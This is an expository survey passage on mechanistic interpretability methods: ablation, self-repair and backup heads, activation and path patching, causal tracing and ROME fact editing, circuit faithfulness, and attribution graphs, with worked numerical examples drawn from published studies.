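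Which ablation method does the least damage depends on the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in convolutional image classifiers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for transformers, where zero ablation was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance. One plausible reason is that ReLU nodes output zero on many inputs even without ablation, whereas an attention head nearly always adds something to the residual stream.

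### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a clean removal may not reveal what the removed part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

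Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only one game, and a neuroscientist might be tempted to call a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, which any program can use. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain circuit to start, removing a transistor from that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. The measurements correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's function from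 them.

Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. AI researchers do roughly this when they study a narrow task such as indirect object identification, but the result then concerns only that task.

One objection, raised by Benster in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is that a damaged chip tends either to crash or to run, while a damaged brain more often behaves in a subtly different way. He describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Some of the fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but losing one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster suggests that mapping modules may therefore teach us more about brains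 than about computers, though he agrees that lesions alone would not explain how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways, including in their redundancy. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment, yet the methods still failed on it.

Neural networks fall between the two. They are as accessible as the simulated chip, but removing parts usually degrades their performance gradually. A graded result carries more information than a crash, but a three-point drop in accuracy still doesn't show what a node computes, just as a game's failure to start doesn't show what a transistor does.

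### Removing the most selective nodes

Feature visualisation and Network Dissection draw attention to nodes that respond strongly to one kind of thing. If these nodes do the important work, removing them should hurt the most. Morcos and colleagues put this to the test in 2018. For each node, they took its average activation on the class it responded to most, $\mu_{\max}$, and its average activation on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and calculated

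$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A node that averages 9 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then ablated the nodes one at a time, treating each channel of a convolutional network as a node. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a node's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective nodes had almost no effect when removed. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective nodes tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective nodes were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on finding the image that most activates a single node may mislead. But they measured selectivity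 only for whole classes such as "dog", and the result may not hold for simpler features such as curves.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found part of the explanation. In each layer of four image classifiers, they sorted the nodes into sixteen equal-sized groups by how selective each node was for a given class and how active it was overall. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

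Removing the group of nodes that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet, removing this group from one layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while no removal lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60. Removing most other selective groups had little effect in AlexNet and VGG16, although several groups mattered in the other two networks. A study that sorts nodes by selectivity alone therefore averages the large effects of a few nodes with the small effects of many others.

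Hayne and colleagues also trained a probe on each group of nodes. The probes did well both on nodes that were selective for the class and on nodes that responded to nearly everything except the class. Yet removing the second group had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so a probe can read information that the network doesn't appear to need.

Morcos and colleagues learned more from removing many nodes in succession than from removing them singly. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with various settings and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell as they removed nodes. Networks whose accuracy fell more slowly also did better on new images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. This is one of the better examples of an internal measurement that predicts something broad about a network, though the new images came from the same dataset and the measurement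 doesn't predict which images the network will get wrong.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests redundancy as another possible explanation for the weak single-node results. If several nodes carry the same information, removing one may not affect performance. The paper also notes that ablation tests only the trained network and so can't determine whether the network needed selective nodes to learn.

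### Two heads with the same job

In the ears-and-whiskers classifier, redundancy hid a node's role only on some photographs, but it can also hide a component's role on every input. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each supply a signal of 4. The output is the larger signal, and the behaviour occurs if it is above 3.

| Removed | Signal from A | Signal from B | Output | Does the behaviour occur? |
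|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Each head has a measured effect of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Adding up the individual effects therefore predicts that removing both heads will have no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. The result also depends on the variant of ablation. If both heads output 4 on every input, their mean outputs are also 4, so mean ablation changes nothing and the researcher will see no effect even from removing both.

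The obvious remedy is to test combinations, but there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output on the task with Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of 2.57 between the model's logits for the right and wrong names (a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities). Removing all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads act as backups. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

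Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. In the example with two heads, B's effect is 0 while A is present and 4 once A is gone, an increase of 4. An irrelevant head's effect is 0 both times. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component on every measurement made of it in the intact model.

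In GPT-2 small, ablating single heads identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.603, not far above guessing. The two-stage method, which first removes the main heads, reached 0.941. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when the experimenters first removed other groups of three heads, matched for how much they disturbed the model, so the method detects backups for particular heads and not just general damage to the model. It needs only two tests per candidate, but a researcher must already know which main heads to remove.

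### Self-repair

In the example, B sends the same signal whether or not A is there. But in language models, later components often change their output when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues first noticed it in 2022 when they discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues made the first large measurement in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, and the total effect is how far that logit falls after resample ablation of the layer.

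In most layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. Removing attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading token's logit, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

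Wang and colleagues had suspected that models compensate for removed components because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model also compensated, and it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues warned that a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant, and that a model may even be most robust to the removal of its more important components.

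Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. The loss of the same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

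Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this restores 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation tends to shrink the stream most, and removing a helpful head this way can raise the correct token's logit.

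Another part of self-repair comes from components that lower the answer's logit. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task to two heads of this kind.

These early studies left open whether the later components detect the loss and react to it. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that nothing needs to react. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. Then, instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they turned it down in steps. Let $a$ be a neuron's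 activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a},$$

which is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the activation takes its value for the opposite answer.

If a later component were a backup that switched on after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. What Ahmad and colleagues found was close to a straight line:

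$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $E_r$ is how much a later component $r$ supports the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the answer more as the original signal weakened. On this account, the components were already responding to the signal before the ablation, which only revealed that response. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, although seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name task followed the same pattern.

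The formula also shows how crude a standard ablation can be. For the node that outputs 10 for a cat and 8 otherwise, the midpoint is 9. On a picture of a cat, replacing the activation with the mean gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −9, far below the −1 that a picture without a cat would produce. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

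The amount of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, on the name task. They removed name-retrieving heads whose direct contribution totalled 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The model with 12 billion recovered only about 0.12, so most of the damage reached the output.

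Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the right answer. They subtracted about 1.1 logits from it in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model had more suppression to release when the signal weakened. If this holds for other tasks, ablating single heads may understate their importance less in large models than the early studies suggested, though the largest model here, at 12 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compressed the heads by rounding their weights, so a developer who finds that compression barely harms a small model can't assume that a larger one will tolerate it.

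## Swapping activations between runs and tracing circuits

Ablation can show that a network needs a component, but not what information the component supplies. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

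### How activation patching works

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with two prompts about capital cities:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin". (Researchers say "corrupted" even when nothing is wrong with the second prompt.)
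3. In the patched run, the model reads the prompt about Germany again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the prompt about France.

If the swap makes "Paris" a more likely answer, the component carries information about which country the prompt named, and later layers use that information. Some writers call this operation an interchange intervention.

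Researchers often measure the change with the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin". Writing $M$ for this number in each run,

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in a corrupted run that leaves the model undecided. If patching one attention head raises the corrupted run's difference to 3, the share restored is $(3-0)/(4-0) = 0.75$. Barez and colleagues warn that this isn't a true share, because it can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results.

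Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two inputs. Both prompts above contain the word "capital", so a component that responds only to that word has the same activation in both runs, and copying the activation changes nothing. To find that component, a researcher would need a different pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

The direction of copying matters too. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each send a signal of 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

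| How the output depends on the heads | Copy A's clean signal into the corrupted run | Copy A's corrupted signal into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It equals the larger signal | Output rises from 0 to 4 | Output stays at 4 |
| It equals the smaller signal | Output stays at 0 | Output falls from 4 to 0 |

Only the first experiment reveals A's role when either head alone is enough, and only the second does when the network needs both. The shares that the heads restore needn't add up to 1, because in the first row A and B would each restore everything.

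In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patch a transformer trained to recognise sounds from spectrograms. They saved its activations on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and copied them, one MLP at a time, into a run on the sound of rain. Patching the first MLP raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753, and patching any one of the first three was enough to change the answer. These results come from one pair of sounds, and different layers might matter for another pair.

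Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. If a component's activation is $a$ in the run to be patched and $a'$ in the other run, the estimate is

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot (a' - a).$$

This assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. For example, if $a$ feeds a ReLU node that is switched off, the gradient through that node is zero, so the estimate will miss an effect that appears only when the node switches on.

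### From locating facts to editing them

Patching became well known through a claim about where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version called causal tracing. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the uncorrupted run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

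They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, the last token of the subject at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

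They then used this location to change facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key $k$ (a vector standing for the subject) into a value $Wk$ (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

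$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer normally receives and limits the disturbance to other memories. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of statements, although ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%.

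If methods such as ROME work because they change a fact where it is stored, the fact should be easiest to edit in the layer where tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

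For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and edit success at nine of the model's 28 layers. The tracing effect is the fraction of the probability lost to noise that came back when they restored the MLPs around that layer. For the Space Needle, noise had cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Edit success is how far ROME raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a fraction of the possible increase.

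At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost everywhere, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. There was therefore very little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits work in the last layer. But this can't fully explain why tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.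 Tracing helped most when the editing task copied the tracing set-up, including its noise.

They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what other layers have contributed. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any given fact equally well. On this view, tracing correctly shows where the information passes in a normal run, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change would be effective.

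### Replies and later evidence

Later studies have mostly supported Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models reached the same conclusion, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients instead. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same kind of site as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing overlapped with that site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

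By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with larger average tracing effects. Tracing failed to predict the best layer for editing a particular fact in GPT-J, but it may still identify a good region on average, so the two findings are compatible.

Even the traced location may be less stable than it appears. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced one fact in GPT-2 XL, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, using three wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third version. These are a few hand-picked prompts, not a systematic test. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), it was at layer 8 in one Qwen3 model and at layer 14 after instruction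 tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Moir* still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit.

Benz and colleagues also show that an edited model can reach the intended answer at an earlier layer than the original model reaches its own. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", "South" becomes the leading candidate only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already led at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer would probably have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

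Even if tracing can't tell an editor where to intervene, a successful edit might still confirm a location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to select 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, then added a direction to each. When they repeated it, editing the selected heads worked clearly better than editing random ones.

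They then replaced that simple intervention with the best one they could find by optimisation, and the selected heads lost their advantage. Optimised edits to 16 random heads were often as effective as edits to the selected heads, and about as good as tuning heads throughout the model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were equally effective. If an engineer can make a model more truthful by editing any of several unrelated places, success at one of them is weak evidence of where the model represents truth.

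In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that editing components chosen for their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, often works no better than updating the entire model. They argue this is because such methods favour the components that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components leaves the fact itself in the model, so a differently worded question may still retrieve it.

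They therefore looked for the earlier step, in which MLPs add facts to the representation of the subject. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the edits by asking the same question in multiple-choice form, and by retraining the model on half of the erased facts to see whether the rest would return. The edits held up better than the alternatives in both tests. So localisation can help with editing, but the researcher has to know what a component does as well as how much it affects the output. For sports facts, finding this out took a lot of manual analysis.

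### Patching a single direction

Since representations often lie along directions and not in single nodes, researchers also patch one direction at a time. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activations on inputs A and B, the patched activation for B is

$$a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\,v.$$

This copies A's value along $v$ and leaves everything else unchanged. An optimiser can search for the $v$ that changes the output most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search may find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

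Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden nodes with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. Only the third node passes the input to the output. The first node also carries the input, but its output weight is 0. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always 0.

We can now patch along the direction midway between the first two nodes, $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$, copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the run with input 5. The third node, which normally carries the signal, doesn't change. Instead, the patch uses the difference in the first node, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the normally dormant second node.

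Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model should name Mary after John gives a drink to someone. They patched between pairs of prompts that differed only in which name came first, trying to make the model answer "John". The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

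| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

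Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, yet patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. As in the small network, most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model. The direction in the residual stream hardly depended on such a part, and other experiments confirmed that the model uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs, because most directions in an MLP's activations have no effect on its output. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, which might explain why ROME works in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact.

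Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop the optimisation method that Makelov and colleagues used. They mainly object that the test would also rule out good explanations. In the small network, the third node clearly carries the signal, but its direction also has a part that can't affect the output. By their calculation, removing that part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

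That number depends on whether one rescales what remains of a direction to length 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, so the third node passes the test, but so does the misleading direction. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions. They think it is meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

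Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so one that moves the logit difference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on facts in which the experimenters optimised a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This seems a fair complaint, since a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other.

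The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on new runs of the task with the two names, they also found a strong direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP. It seems sensible to patch the whole component as well, and to be suspicious when patching a small part of it appears to have a larger effect than patching the whole.

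### Assembling a circuit

A patch identifies one component. To explain a behaviour, researchers want a circuit, which also specifies how the components pass information to each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for the same task, indirect object identification. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model could find the two names, detect that "John" appears twice, and answer "Mary".

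To trace connections, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which copies an activation along one connection only. If head 1 sends information to heads 2 and 3, the researcher can change what head 2 receives and leave head 3's input alone. They started at the output and worked backwards:

- Three name mover heads in late layers affect the output directly. They attend to "Mary" and copy it.
- Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 tell the name movers where not to look, mainly by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second.
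- Duplicate token heads, induction heads and previous token heads, in earlier layers, detect that "John" has already appeared.

The circuit also includes the eight backup heads and two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. In total, it contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and these 26 fall into seven groups.

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ the logit difference of the whole model $M$.

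**Faithfulness** means that the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the whole model. The whole model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the whole model's performance.

**Completeness** means that the circuit still behaves like the model when the same heads are removed from both. For every group of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.

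**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head $h$, there should be some group of heads $K$ such that removing $h$ as well as $K$ has a large additional effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{h\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$.

The two-head example, where the output equals the larger signal, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit containing only head A outputs 4, the same as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing A drops the circuit's output to 0, while the whole model still outputs 4 because it has B, so the circuit fails the completeness test. The minimality test removes a group $K$ to solve the opposite problem, that B seems useless while A is present. Once A has been removed as part of $K$, removing B changes the output.

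The circuit for the names did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random groups of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the worst possible groups still found large gaps, so some part of the mechanism was missing from the circuit. Nobody can check every group, because 26 heads form about 67 million groups.

Wu and colleagues later found that more heads contribute than the list suggests, although the listed heads contribute the most. Two of the S-inhibition heads are in layer 8, and they are the most important heads in that layer for signalling the position of the repeated name. But when Wu and colleagues patched a direction found in those two heads together, the answer changed as intended less than 20% of the time, compared with about half the time for the layer's attention output as a whole. In the next layer, they needed up to 11 of the 12 heads to transfer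 the right name as well as the full layer could.

Wang and colleagues did a great deal of manual work to find this circuit, and later researchers have tried to automate the search. According to Barez and colleagues, ACDC works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and deletes those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which is much faster but less exact. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to delete. They tend to find smaller circuits, but their results may vary with the training settings.

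### How far to trust a circuit score

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher removes everything outside the circuit. The researcher chooses whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, whether to replace activations with averages or with values from other prompts, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that published circuits could score very differently after seemingly unimportant changes to these choices. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

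The order of averaging and dividing can change how closely a circuit appears to match the whole model. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit has 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%, which suggests a perfect match even though the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%.

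A second problem is that several circuits may pass the same test. With the two interchangeable heads, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B are equally faithful and equally small. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and many different interpretations of the same circuit. When they instead started with a candidate algorithm and looked for it inside the network, they again found more than one match. Explanations of large models may be less ambiguous, since a richer task places more constraints on them. But nobody can check every circuit in a large model, so a researcher who finds one good circuit doesn't know how many others would have scored as well.

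This matters for prediction because two circuits that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on a new one. If head B stops working on questions in French, the circuit with only A will predict the model's answers correctly, while the circuit with only B will predict failure. The original faithfulness scores give no reason to prefer either circuit.

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They add that components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which often matter most for safety.

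The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, across four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for finding circuits. Methods based on gradients and methods that learn which connections to delete did best. The other part scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. A method that learns a direction from labelled examples did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary nodes. A good score shows that a method finds components that matter on the benchmark's tasks, but it doesn't show which of several equally good circuits is the right one.

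### Attribution graphs

The nodes of the circuit for Mary and John are attention heads, and a researcher has to work out separately what each head does. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that builds circuits from more readable units. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

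The first step is to build a replacement model. The researchers train a new component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the original MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads.

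For a given prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of the active features and the influence each has on the others. Barez and colleagues give the strength of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}.$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the stream and the attention heads carry that vector to the target, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction the target responds to. If the source has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the target's input by 0.5, the connection has a strength of 1. The formula sums over layers because a feature can write to several later layers.

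The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, so the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between the original MLP's output on that prompt and what the features reproduced. With these nodes included and the attention patterns fixed at their original values, the graph gives exactly the same output as Claude. But error nodes have no interpretation, so a graph in which much of the influence comes from them reproduces the answer without explaining it. Fixing the attention patterns also means the graph can't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

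One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then tested this on Claude itself. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes a replacement model and might show a mechanism that Claude doesn't use.

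The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the method would work on prompts from ordinary users. They also cautioned that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Work in 2026 has tried to make such circuits easier to read and to find them for ordinary requests. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Draye and colleagues that simplified the graphs by making attention patterns sparser, so that fewer components carried influence between features. Wu and Barez adapted a gradient-based method to find circuits for individual prompts, including complicated questions in everyday language, and proposed a faithfulness score that always lies between 0 and 1.

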